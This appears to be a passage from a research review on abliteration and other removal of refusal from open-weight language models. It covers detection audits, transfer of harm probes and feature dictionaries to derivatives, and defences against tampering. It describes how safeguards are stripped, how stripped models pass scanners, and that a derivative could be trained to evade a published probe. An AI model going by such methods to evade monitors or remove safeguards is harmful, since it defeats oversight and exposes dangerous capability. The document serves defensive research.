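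The abliterated Llama and Gemma may differ only in degree. Let c again be the cosine between the deleted direction and a layer's own difference of means. If the spread is equal on every axis, a share √(1 − c²) of the separation survives the projection. The cosine between the new and old differences of means is also √(1 − c²). So if abliteration is a clean projection and later layers add nothing, this cosine should equal the share of the separation that remains.

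Messenger gives the cosine and the separation for one layer of each pair. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation fell from 4.70 to 4.01, a share of 0.85. In Llama, the cosine was 0.55 and the separation fell from 5.67 to 2.42, a share of 0.43. (The table's 3.33 comes from another layer, where the abliterated model's separation was larger.) The prediction is close for Gemma and rough for Llama. Both models seem to have undergone a similar operation that removed more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in Llama than in Gemma.

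Messenger attributes the contrast to different procedures. Gemma 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The uploader reported that this made the standard weight edit work less well, and changed the method. The explanation is plausible because the normalisation also rescales each entry by its own learned factor, so an output with no component along r can gain one.

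The abliterated Gemma also passes the check meant to detect it. Its cosine of 0.83 is above the required 0.8, and its separation changed by only about 15 per cent at the same layer, yet the paper lists the model as failing. Over a wide range of layers, the average cosine was 0.84 and the lowest was 0.70. The documentation for the scanner, *AMS*, requires only 0.7, which the model would meet at practically every layer.

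DarkIdol is the most interesting case for what survives, and the least well documented. Its separation stayed between 4.01 and 5.45 at every layer from 20 to 90 per cent of the model's depth, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain why it passed. Messenger describes DarkIdol's direction as preserved but reports no cosine for it, either in the comparison with the references or in the appendix. The high separation can't replace that number, because a direction could turn by 90 degrees and still separate harmful from harmless requests just as well.

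It is also not known how DarkIdol was made. In *Request*, a page asking for compressed copies of the model, its maker, aifeifei798, mentions a readjusted "module combination" and improved role-play, but no training procedure. That could mean a merge, a fine-tune or both. Messenger suggests that training may have changed mainly the last layers or the choice of words at the output, but says this is unverified. Reward training is another possibility, since it left activations closest to the original's in Kabir and Tiganj's matched comparison.

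### Dolphin and structure that nobody installed

Messenger classifies Dolphin as an example of safety training being removed, but there was probably none to remove. According to the model card, *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, Dolphin's maker fine-tuned all the weights of the base version of Llama-3-8B on data filtered "to remove alignment and bias". *AISA* (2026), which made similar models for its own tests, describes one of them as "minimal alignment rather than active safety removal".

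Dolphin and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reference in the table, were therefore post-trained separately from the same base model, and their cosine of 0.38 compares the results of that training. Messenger reports that Dolphin's separation is 53 per cent lower than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's. If that figure refers to harmful content, as the corresponding one for the abliterated Llama does, then Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a separation of about 2.8 and would itself get a warning.

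A base model is the fairer reference. A later Dolphin model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, has a separation of 1.38, with an interval from 0.46 to 2.39. The base model has a separation of 0.69, with an interval from 0.76 to 2.70. The intervals largely overlap, so there is no sign that Dolphin's training reduced the separation.

"No safety structure" is also too strong a description of Dolphin 2.9. Its separation was 4.05 on the refusal pairs and 4.45 on the prompt-injection pairs, compared with 1.64 and 1.44 in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The refusal pairs also contrast harmful and harmless requests, such as writing malware and writing a script that organises files, so Dolphin separated harmful from harmless requests well in one set of pairs and badly in another.

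The wording may explain part of this. In several of the published harmful-content pairs, both prompts end in the same words, whereas in one refusal pair, one prompt ends in "terrorist attack" and the other in "community event", so the final token alone could be enough to distinguish them. The safest conclusion is that Dolphin carries little information about harm to the end of certain questions. Even this may not apply beyond Llama, since the base version of Gemma-2-9B would pass the scanner without any safety training.

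### An audit that combines activations and weights

In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) used a larger sample and a more direct measurement. Hurtado's audit takes a candidate model and its original, and uses two signals to test whether someone has removed refusal from the candidate.

The first is the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the original's refusal direction. With r taken from the original at each layer,

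gap = average over the middle layers of (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) · r

ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the original

An untouched model has a ρ of 1, and one that has lost the whole signal along r has a ρ of 0. The direction r stays fixed here, whereas Messenger's scanner refits the direction in every model and so can't show whether the separation still lies along the original one.

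The second signal comes from the singular value decomposition of the weight difference. If the pieces of a matrix ΔW have sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, then

E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

is the largest piece's share of the total, averaged over matrices that write to the residual stream. A complete abliteration has only one piece, so E is 1. An edit made of four equal pieces would give 0.25.

Hurtado's registry lists 273 checkpoints, meaning published sets of weights, but one workstation could process only some of them. Both a behavioural label and a measurement were available for 71 models. An automatic grader judged that 57 of these complied with harmful requests. The other 14 still refused despite being labelled as stripped, and Hurtado left them out. The comparison group has 37 harmless edits: 28 fine-tunes and 9 merges.

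These are the shares of models that each signal flagged:

| Signal | Stripped models flagged | Harmless edits flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ below 0.5 | 63% | 14% | 0.84 |
| E of at least 0.5 | 90% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Both combined | 93% | 14% | 0.95 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stripped model scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless edit, so guessing would give 0.5. Hurtado combines the signals by converting each into standard deviations from its average, reversing the sign of ρ, and adding them. The combined score missed 4 of the 57 stripped models. When the cut-off was set using other model families, the audit still caught 90 per cent of stripped models and falsely flagged 11 per cent of harmless edits.

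The two signals work better together because they fail on different models. ρ misses edits that remove refusal along several directions, since the difference of means captures only part of such a change. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse only after the prompt ends. E often detects both, because an edit can target a different direction in every layer and still change each matrix along only one direction.

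But E shows only that someone made a concentrated edit, not what the edit did. When Hurtado deleted a direction at right angles to r, E was 1 even though the model kept refusing (ρ = 0.99). E was also 1 for a model trained to refuse more. The comparison group contains no models with strengthened safety training, so the audit's false alarm rate may be higher in practice.

Both signals need a trusted original because they measure only differences from it. If the supposed original had also lost its refusals, the two models would match and the audit would find nothing wrong. An honest mistake about which model is the original does less harm. For one abliterated Qwen3 model, E was 1.0 when compared with the chat model it came from and 0.77 when compared with the base model, because the weight difference from the base model also includes the developer's post-training. Hurtado recommends getting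 the original from its publisher with a signed hash, rather than using whatever the uploader names. Even then, a determined owner can train a model that passes the audit and still complies with harmful requests.

An audit's flag should only prompt a closer look. Sokhansanj's count suggests that fewer than 1 in 200 models on Hugging Face are advertised as having had their safeguards removed. If 1 in 200 of the models screened were stripped, and an audit caught 90 per cent of those but also flagged 11 per cent of the rest, only 4 of every 100 flagged models would be stripped.

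The rates for the separate signals are more informative about what survives than the combined accuracy. More than a third of the stripped models kept at least half of the gap along the original's refusal direction but complied anyway. Hurtado also ran Messenger's scanner on these models. Its basic check, with a cut-off calibrated on other families, caught only 35 per cent of the stripped ones. Most therefore still separated harmful from harmless requests well enough to pass, although some of the misses are probably due to noise.

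### Refusal directions as family marks

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, tried to use the refusal direction to tell where a model came from, to help developers recognise unauthorised copies of their models. This could work on a stripped model only if some of the original's refusal direction survived.

They computed a unit-length difference of means at each layer from about 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts, then averaged the directions over the middle 90 per cent of layers. The result is one direction per model, which they call its fingerprint. They compared popular derivatives with seven originals of 2 to 70 billion parameters:

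| Relationship | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy and its original | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapter and its original | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tune and its original | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merge and its original | 0.67–0.79 |
| Model with its refusals removed (two cases) | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Models from different families | 0.03 at most |

In a larger test, Xu and Sheng matched each of 76 derivatives to the closest of six families and got every one right. None of the 76 had been deliberately stripped of safety training, so the test didn't measure how well the matching works on stripped models.

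It is also weaker evidence about refusal than it seems. Nothing makes separately trained models use the same axes, so a direction from one should have a cosine near zero with a direction from another. The measured values between families are about what random directions would give. A derivative inherits its axes from the original's weights, so a direction for French text would probably identify the family just as well. In a smaller comparison with 48 derivatives, two methods that don't use refusal also identified every family correctly.

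The ordinary derivatives provide the control group that Messenger's comparison lacks. Of the 28 cosines that Xu and Sheng report for ordinary derivatives, 10 are below 0.8, including those for all seven merges. A rule that flagged every model below 0.8 would therefore flag many whose makers did not target refusal. The abliterated Gemma, at 0.83, had changed less by this measure than a typical merge. The studies used different prompts and layers, so the comparison is only approximate.

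Other drastic changes can turn the direction as far as stripping does. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had cosines of 0.53 to 0.63 with other Llama-3.1-8B derivatives, except for a pruned model (one with many weights set to zero). The pruned model had cosines of only about 0.3 with all the others. Xu and Sheng suggest that a fall to about 0.5 could serve as evidence of tampering with safety training. An investigator would first have to rule out distillation and pruning.

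The two stripped models may also have been compared with the wrong original. Their names indicate that both come from Llama-3-8B, but the paper's list of originals includes only Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng used Llama 3.1, part of the fall reflects the difference between the two releases. Still, the abliterated model's figure of 0.47 is close to the average of 0.45 that Messenger found across the layers of an abliterated Llama 3.1, which was certainly compared with the right original.

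### Differences that aren't in the weights

A published model includes other files besides its weights. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model, with both abliterated versions from the same uploader. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that wrapped the system prompt in brackets and stray formatting codes, so the original and abliterated Gemma models received different text.

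Fafuła noticed this by checking the prompts token by token, then discarded the run and repeated it with the original model's template. Comparing activations at the last token of a prompt would be just as vulnerable to this error, and a researcher could mistake a change in the template for a change in the weights.

Some differences remained after the correction. The models had to predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the next week, a task that no model refused. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Their stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 11 points in Qwen. This uploader's abliteration therefore changes more than refusal, and part of the change depends on the model.

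### What the three studies jointly establish

The projection formula makes the three studies' figures comparable. If k is the cosine between the old and new directions after a clean projection, the fraction of the gap that remains along the old direction, Hurtado's ρ, is k². The cosines of 0.47 and 0.55 in abliterated Llama models correspond to ρ values of 0.22 and 0.30. Hurtado measured between 0.04 and 0.24 in abliterated models from two families. The abliterated Gemma's cosine of 0.83 corresponds to a ρ of 0.69, which would put it among the roughly one-third of stripped models that kept more than half of the gap.

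The studies show that stripped models keep the original models' axes, and that their new harmful-to-harmless direction resembles the old one far more than expected by chance. Most of the signal along the old direction is usually gone. The size of the loss is a poor guide to behaviour, since the abliterated Gemma lost less than the abliterated Llama and complied at least as often. *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) also reports measurable changes in published stripped models from two families, but its proprietary test of model identity doesn't show which functions changed.

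None of the three studies tested the effect of changing a model's activations, so they can't show whether the remaining separation still helps a model judge requests or whether a repair could use it to restore refusal.

The samples also leave out much of what people download. 10a Labs found that models built on Chinese originals, mostly Qwen, have made up between 43 and 55 per cent of new uncensored repositories since the spring of 2025, but Messenger's five modified models include none. Most of Hurtado's stripped models are abliterations. DarkIdol may be the only model in Messenger's sample made by further training a safety-trained original, and its training is undocumented. Nearly all the evidence about the internals of safety-removal fine-tunes still comes from models that researchers made themselves.

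## Can probes, feature dictionaries and steering vectors be reused on a derivative?

Researchers have built feature dictionaries, harm probes and steering vectors for a few popular models, but repeating that work for thousands of derivatives would be impractical. To build the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models, which took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Reusing these tools unchanged on a derivative would avoid that work, but most of the evidence that they carry over comes from models whose refusals nobody had tried to remove.

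### Dictionaries moved from base models to chat models

The first tests compared base models with the chat models made from them. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on a base model's middle-layer activations and another on the chat model's. They replaced the chat model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the loss was 1.70 with the original activations, 1.78 with the chat model's own dictionary and 1.80 with the base model's.

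Researchers often convert these losses into a percentage:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation deleted − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activation deleted − normal loss)

Deleting the activation raises the loss to 10.37. The base model's dictionary recovers 98.85 per cent of that increase, and the chat model's own recovers 99.01 per cent. Both percentages overstate how well the dictionaries work, because deletion wrecks the model, and Kissane and colleagues call it a very unrealistic baseline. The gap is wider in explained variance, which is 60.9 per cent with the base model's dictionary and 69.2 per cent with the chat model's own.

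The transfer also failed in two ways. In the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, probably because the two models' weights differ more than usual. In every model, dictionaries also failed on tokens with abnormally large activations. These were fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and, in Mistral, line breaks, and the main results exclude them. Briefly training the base model's dictionary on the chat model's activations largely fixed this second problem, using 5 million tokens compared with 800 million for a new dictionary.

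Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 replies written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model, but they left noticeably more variance unexplained. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and that the new chat-specific features have little effect on next-token prediction. If that is right, loss is a poor way to test for features that safety training added.

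### Diffusion models and pruned models

Kissane's team tested only middle layers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. At five of the layers, a dictionary from the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned model as one trained on that model. At the deepest, layer 27, the base model's dictionary raised the loss much more, both on ordinary text and on the model's replies to instructions. A dictionary that works in the middle layers may therefore not work near the output, where fine-tuning tends to change activations most.

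Pruning is a harsher change. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in Gemma-2-2B's attention and MLP layers. A dictionary trained on the original model still explained 86.7 per cent of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, compared with 88.3 per cent for a dictionary trained on the pruned model. But the original dictionary raised the loss less, from 3.13 to 3.23, while the new one raised it to 3.30.

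Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that a published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 per cent of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4 per cent after they pruned half the weights with the gentler of two methods. They conclude that the dictionary remains usable. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, from 64 to 34,020. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations well even in a model that can no longer predict text.

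They also report that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. After one 30 per cent pruning, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features had a close match in a dictionary trained on the pruned model, compared with 15 per cent of the most common fifth. If stripping worked like pruning, refusal features might also survive well, because they are rare in ordinary text. But the two dictionaries seem to have started from the same random values. A feature that rarely activates gets few training updates, so it could stay close to its starting value in both dictionaries whether or not the model kept the concept. When the team trained dictionaries on the same model from different starting values, fewer than 4 per cent of features matched.

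Borobia and colleagues found that surviving features mattered no more to the model's output than lost ones. That test is also weak, because it replaced each activation with a reconstruction that lacked one feature, so every measurement included the dictionary's general error. The two groups differed by at most 1.2 per cent, as we would expect if that error accounted for most of the effect.

### Why a good average can miss the change

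Suppose activations have an average squared length of 100, and a refusal feature contributes 25 of that on one token in a thousand. A dictionary that lacks the feature leaves an extra quarter of the variance unexplained on that token. Averaged over ordinary text, the extra error is 0.025 per cent, which is too small to notice.

A feature that the derivative has lost may cause no reconstruction error. If the refusal feature never activates in the derivative, the old dictionary gives it a score of zero and reconstructs everything else as before. Reconstruction error can reveal something the derivative has gained, but finding a loss requires comparing which features activate in the two models on the same harmful prompts.

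After abliteration, the derivative's activations have no component along the refusal direction r, but the old dictionary's reconstructions can have one, because many of its features point partly along r. Replacing the activations with those reconstructions would restore some of what the edit removed. In principle, this could make the model refuse again, and a researcher might mistake the dictionary's effect for a refusal mechanism that survived the edit.

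### An estimate for an old harm probe

A probe depends on one direction, so we can estimate how it would do on a derivative. Suppose the derivative's harmful and harmless requests are d standard deviations apart along a unit direction b, and the old probe uses a unit direction a. The gap between the two means has a component of d × cos(a, b) along a. If the noise is equally large in every direction and in both groups, the spread along a is the same as along b, so

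separation for the old probe = d × cos(a, b)

accuracy = Φ(d × cos(a, b) / 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The accuracy is for equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with the cut-off halfway between the derivative's two means.

Messenger's values for one layer of each abliterated model give these results:

| | Abliterated Llama | Abliterated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
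| Separation along the derivative's own direction | 2.42 | 4.01 |
| Cosine with the original's direction | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Separation for the old probe | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Accuracy along the derivative's own direction | 89% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the old probe, new cut-off | 75% | 95% |
| Harmful requests flagged, old cut-off | 7% | 84% |

The accuracies and flag rates are illustrative, not measured. The separations used to derive them are probably overestimates, because they come from the same prompts used to compute the directions.

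The last row shows why a fixed alarm threshold may fail sooner than the probe. It assumes that the cut-off was halfway between the original's two means and that the edit did not change the harmless requests' mean or the noise. In the original Llama, the means were 5.67 apart, so the cut-off was 2.84 above the harmless mean. The derivative's harmful requests average only 1.33 above it, so few reach the cut-off. Someone watching the alarm would conclude that the model rarely receives harmful requests, although the probe would still rank most pairs of harmful and harmless requests correctly.

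The assumption of equal noise is too pessimistic for a clean abliteration, because the edit removes the noise along r as well as the signal. The derivative's activations contain nothing along r, so if b is the old probe's direction, a, with its component along r removed, the old probe's scores are the scores along b multiplied by a constant. The old probe would then rank requests exactly as well as b does, and a new cut-off would bring its accuracy to 89 per cent in Llama and 98 per cent in Gemma. The old cut-off would still be wrong, and in Llama it would catch fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests. But a probe that pointed exactly along r would give every prompt the same score, so changing the cut-off would not help.

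### Direct tests of old probes

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the closest test of the estimate. Tsatsos trained a harm probe on each of four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, then applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1.

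The prompts came from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The probes ranked requests well in the base models, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93. In the successors, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second collection, which Tsatsos never used for training, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. However, the direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

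Although these changes are small, a newly trained probe beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033 in every successor, because the successors' activations separated the two groups slightly better than the base models' did.

Tsatsos also checked the cosine rule. In the DeepSeek models, it predicted that the old probe would keep 82 to 86 per cent of the separation available to a new one, but the probe kept 88 to 98 per cent. This may be because part of the turn was into directions that don't affect the probe's output. In the chat models, the result was above the prediction twice and below it twice, so the rule is only a rough guide. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned about as far as the safety direction in the DeepSeek models. A turn of 30 degrees therefore seems to be an ordinary effect of that much training, and is little evidence of a change specific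 to safety.

The cut-off was less stable than the ranking. The probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent in the DeepSeek models. Changing the prompts had an even larger effect than changing the model. With the model unchanged, a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe requests caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic requests in the second collection.

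The probes that transferred were partly detecting wording. A classifier given only the text scored 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes. On the second collection, it scored 0.64 and the base-model probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, so in the weakest case the activations added only 0.03.

None of these successors had lost a safety mechanism, and their directions turned by at most 35 degrees. The direction turned by about 34 degrees in the abliterated Gemma, but by 57 in the abliterated Llama and by an average of 54 in the harmful fine-tunes that Tian and colleagues made. The studies scaled their activations differently, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that many stripped models have changed more than any model on which Tsatsos tested a probe.

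Probes may be easier to reuse on reward-trained derivatives. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the probe on models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. The models' activations were almost identical to the base models', and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. This fits with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that reward training changed activations least. But Tsatsos's models had not learned to comply with requests they once refused, so the old probe still needs to be tested on models that have.

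Results are more mixed for probes that predict the numbers a chat model would give if it answered questions it normally refuses, such as the average IQ of a country. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained these probes on Gemma 2 and Yi base models and applied them to the chat versions. For many questions about countries and occupations, the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. They often did much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the probes trained on the chat model were also poor.

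Training can also make a probe unreliable if the probe's score is part of the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models this way and warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. One remedy it examines is fitting new probes after every update to the model. Someone who wanted a derivative to evade a published probe could use the same kind of objective, so a low score from an old probe is weak evidence if the derivative's maker had access to that probe.

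### Steering vectors

A steering vector has the same length as the residual stream, so anyone can copy it from an original to a derivative, but it may not have the same effect there. For refusal, the effect seems to depend on how the derivative was made, since Kabir and Tiganj's repair worked well after abliteration but hardly at all after imitation.

A steering vector that still works on a derivative may need a different strength. In the original model, steering adds to whatever component the activations already have along the refusal direction. Complete abliteration sets that component to zero, so steering at the same strength may not reach the level at which later layers refuse.

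Most evidence on other kinds of vector comes from models that have not been stripped. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map with an offset between the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used it to transfer vectors that change the language of a reply. For some languages, the transferred vector worked almost as well as one computed in the larger model, and for others it hardly worked. Few fell in between, so success in transferring one vector is poor evidence that another will transfer.

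A learned map could also correct for directions that rotated during fine-tuning, but it could make lost structure appear to have survived. A map from an abliterated model back to its original can estimate the missing refusal component from other axes that vary with it, so an old probe might work well through the map. That would be useful for monitoring and would show that the derivative still has information correlated with the lost signal, but it would not show that the derivative's own later layers receive that signal.

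### Circuits

A circuit, a set of attention heads and MLPs that together produce a behaviour, is harder to reuse than a direction because its components must also still affect each other in the same way. Tsatsos cites work by Prakash and colleagues in which fine-tuning preserved a circuit that tracks which object has which property. The same components did the same job more strongly after fine-tuning.

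Refusal circuits seem less stable across post-training methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) taught three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating replies, by imitating replies that first reason about safety, and by learning from preferences. For each base model, the three methods produced different refusal directions. The important components also differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest effect after plain imitation came from one attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusal. After imitation of replies with safety reasoning, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. Preference training spread the effect over many MLPs.

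Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method, but the preference-trained models were trained on 11,179 prompts and the others on 20,000, so the data may explain some of the differences. Either way, two assistants made from the same base model can refuse through different components. A circuit found in Llama-3-8B-Instruct may therefore not exist in Dolphin, which comes from the same base model but had separate post-training.

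An abliterated model is a more favourable case because the edit doesn't change any matrix that reads from the residual stream. A head that detects the word "explosive" could work as before if it doesn't depend on r. But later components may receive different inputs, as seems to have happened in the abliterated Gemma that reported injected concepts more often. The original model's circuit is a reasonable first guess for an abliterated derivative, provided someone then tests it.

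### What to recheck before reuse

Reusing a probe, feature dictionary or steering vector requires checking the derivative's lineage. Tsatsos quotes a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that directions for detecting hidden bad behaviour worked across models with the same base but not across different bases. The immediate parent matters too, as the Dolphin models show. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project on fine-tunes for coding and mathematics, found that dictionaries transferred better when the models' activations were more alike. Measuring that similarity is an easy way to identify hopeless cases, but it can't confirm that refusal features survived.

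The other checks depend on the result:

| Result | Check on the derivative | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | Reconstruction error and active features on harmful prompts, compared with the original | Error rises mainly on harmful prompts, or refusal features stop activating |
| Probe | Old and new probes on the same held-out prompts, judged by ranking and then by cut-off | The new probe ranks much better, or the old cut-off flags too many or too few |
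| Steering vector | Effect at several strengths on harmful and harmless prompts, compared with control directions | No more effect than a control, or refusal of everything |
| Circuit | Patching of the same components | Patching them no longer changes whether the model refuses |

The dictionary check should use the chat format and include the template's closing tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. Kissane and colleagues' main test used web text without a chat format, so it lacked these tokens. The check should cover each feature's meaning as well as its presence. Tsatsos reports that Galichin and colleagues found that features from base models stay relevant in chat models but activate in different patterns. A label such as "request for a weapon" may therefore need to be rechecked against the passages that activate the feature.

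It helps to know how well a probe worked before the model changed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests probes for truth on held-out data in Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, where they had AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966, before applying them to fine-tuned versions of those models. Without that test, a probe that never generalised could be mistaken for one that fine-tuning broke.

If the old probe ranks requests well but its cut-off is wrong, it only needs a new cut-off. If a new probe trained on the derivative ranks them much better, it should replace the old one. Training a new probe takes little extra work, because testing the old one already requires labelled prompts, and Tsatsos trained each probe on only 450. Reusing a dictionary saves far more work, because training one may take hundreds of millions of tokens.

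A monitor that only has to flag harmful requests can rely on a probe that ranks them well, even if the signal doesn't affect the model's output. Showing that a stripped model still uses its old harm representation also requires a causal test on the derivative.

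## What does this imply for making open models resist tampering?

If refusal only controls whether a model uses abilities that stay intact, removing it should expose those abilities. A developer who strengthens only refusal then has to make it withstand anyone who can change the weights. Researchers can test whether removing refusal exposes the abilities by measuring a model's willingness to answer separately from its ability to answer well.

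### Willingness and ability

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how dangerous a model is with a product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security that the model answers correctly. The questions are worded so that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in accuracy multiplied by compliance before and after someone removes the safeguards. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with size.

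We should expect that because the formula multiplies compliance by accuracy. Suppose stripping raises compliance from 0.1 to 0.9 in two models and leaves their accuracy unchanged. If the small model has an accuracy of 0.35 and the large one 0.75, the gaps between their products before and after stripping are 0.28 and 0.60. The product overstates what weak models can do, though. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores 0.25 by guessing and gets a gap of 0.20. Recognising a right answer is also easier than writing out a procedure that works.

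Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured both things on one task. They asked three Qwen2.5 coding models to rewrite 70 safe programs so that each contained a common database security flaw, which would give flaw detectors something to train on. Three automatic checkers and two of the researchers judged the results. These are the averages over three runs, in per cent:

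| Model | Programs | Refusal before | Refusal after abliteration | Success before | Success after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Long | 0.0 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 25.0 |
| | Short | 6.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B | Long | 73.3 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| | Short | 4.7 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 89.3 |
| 14B | Long | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| | Short | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter model looked incapable before the edit and succeeded almost every time after it. The smallest model hardly ever refused, so the edit had no hidden ability to expose. It usually failed by copying the safe program and adding a comment, or by changing the wrong part. The study covers one kind of flaw in one model family, but it fits the argument well, because removing refusal exposed existing ability and added none.

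*Ablating Safety* gives limited support to the slogan "willing but unable". Averaged over three small Qwen2.5 models, ablating the refusal direction raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 per cent, while the score on legitimate security tasks rose from just 0.46 to 0.50. But refusals on the security tasks fell only from 17 to 11 per cent, so newly attempted tasks could add no more than about 0.06 to the score. The compliance and task scores also come from different requests, with only ten unsafe ones per model, and the compliance score doesn't measure whether answers were correct. A more useful comparison is with adapters trained on 240 similar security tasks. These added skill that ablation didn't, raising the score to 0.87 while unsafe compliance stayed at 13 per cent.

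A defence can therefore make refusal harder to remove, make the model work badly once refusal is gone, or keep the dangerous ability out of the model in the first place.

### Spreading refusal out

Most refusals are short and formulaic. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction, which an edit can delete. They trained three chat models on 4,289 longer refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. Each long refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines and explains why the request is wrong.

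They abliterated the standard and the retrained models and gave each 550 harmful questions. The last column is the retrained model's score on a general knowledge test before and after the edit. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | Standard refusal, before and after | Extended refusal, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0, 20.7 | 100.0, 92.7 | 46.4, 41.8 |
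| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1, 15.1 | 100.0, 90.9 | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8, 13.6 | 100.0, 96.7 | 59.6, 54.4 |

The retraining lowered general-knowledge scores by about a point. Abliteration then damaged two of the retrained models more than the standard ones, which lost at most 1.6 points. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal has become more entangled with the rest of the model, so an attacker has to damage more of the model to remove it.

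Their internal evidence is less convincing. They measured the distance between the average final-layer activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Abliteration cut this distance by 26 to 38 per cent in the standard models but by only 10 to 18 per cent in the retrained ones, and they take the smaller drop to explain why refusal survived. But the remaining distance can't be what keeps a model refusing, because after abliteration the retrained Llama had a smaller distance than the standard Llama (61 versus 83) and still refused more than four times as often.

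Timing could explain the result instead. A retrained model writes an overview before it declines, so, like some reasoning models, it may decide whether to refuse after the point in the text where the researchers measured the refusal direction. Refusal would then have moved to later tokens without spreading over more dimensions. The scoring may also make the defence look more effective than it is, because the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a reply that stopped after a harmless overview could count as a refusal.

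### Training with the refusal direction missing

Other defences ablate the refusal direction during training, so the model must learn to refuse without it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews two of them. One cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 per cent. The other, which ablates the direction at random moments in training, cut attack success by about 95 per cent.

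These models don't necessarily refuse through many directions. A model can resist a particular edit because its refusal signal is somewhere the edit doesn't reach. Young also describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose adversarial safety training left refusal low-dimensional and moved it to an earlier layer.

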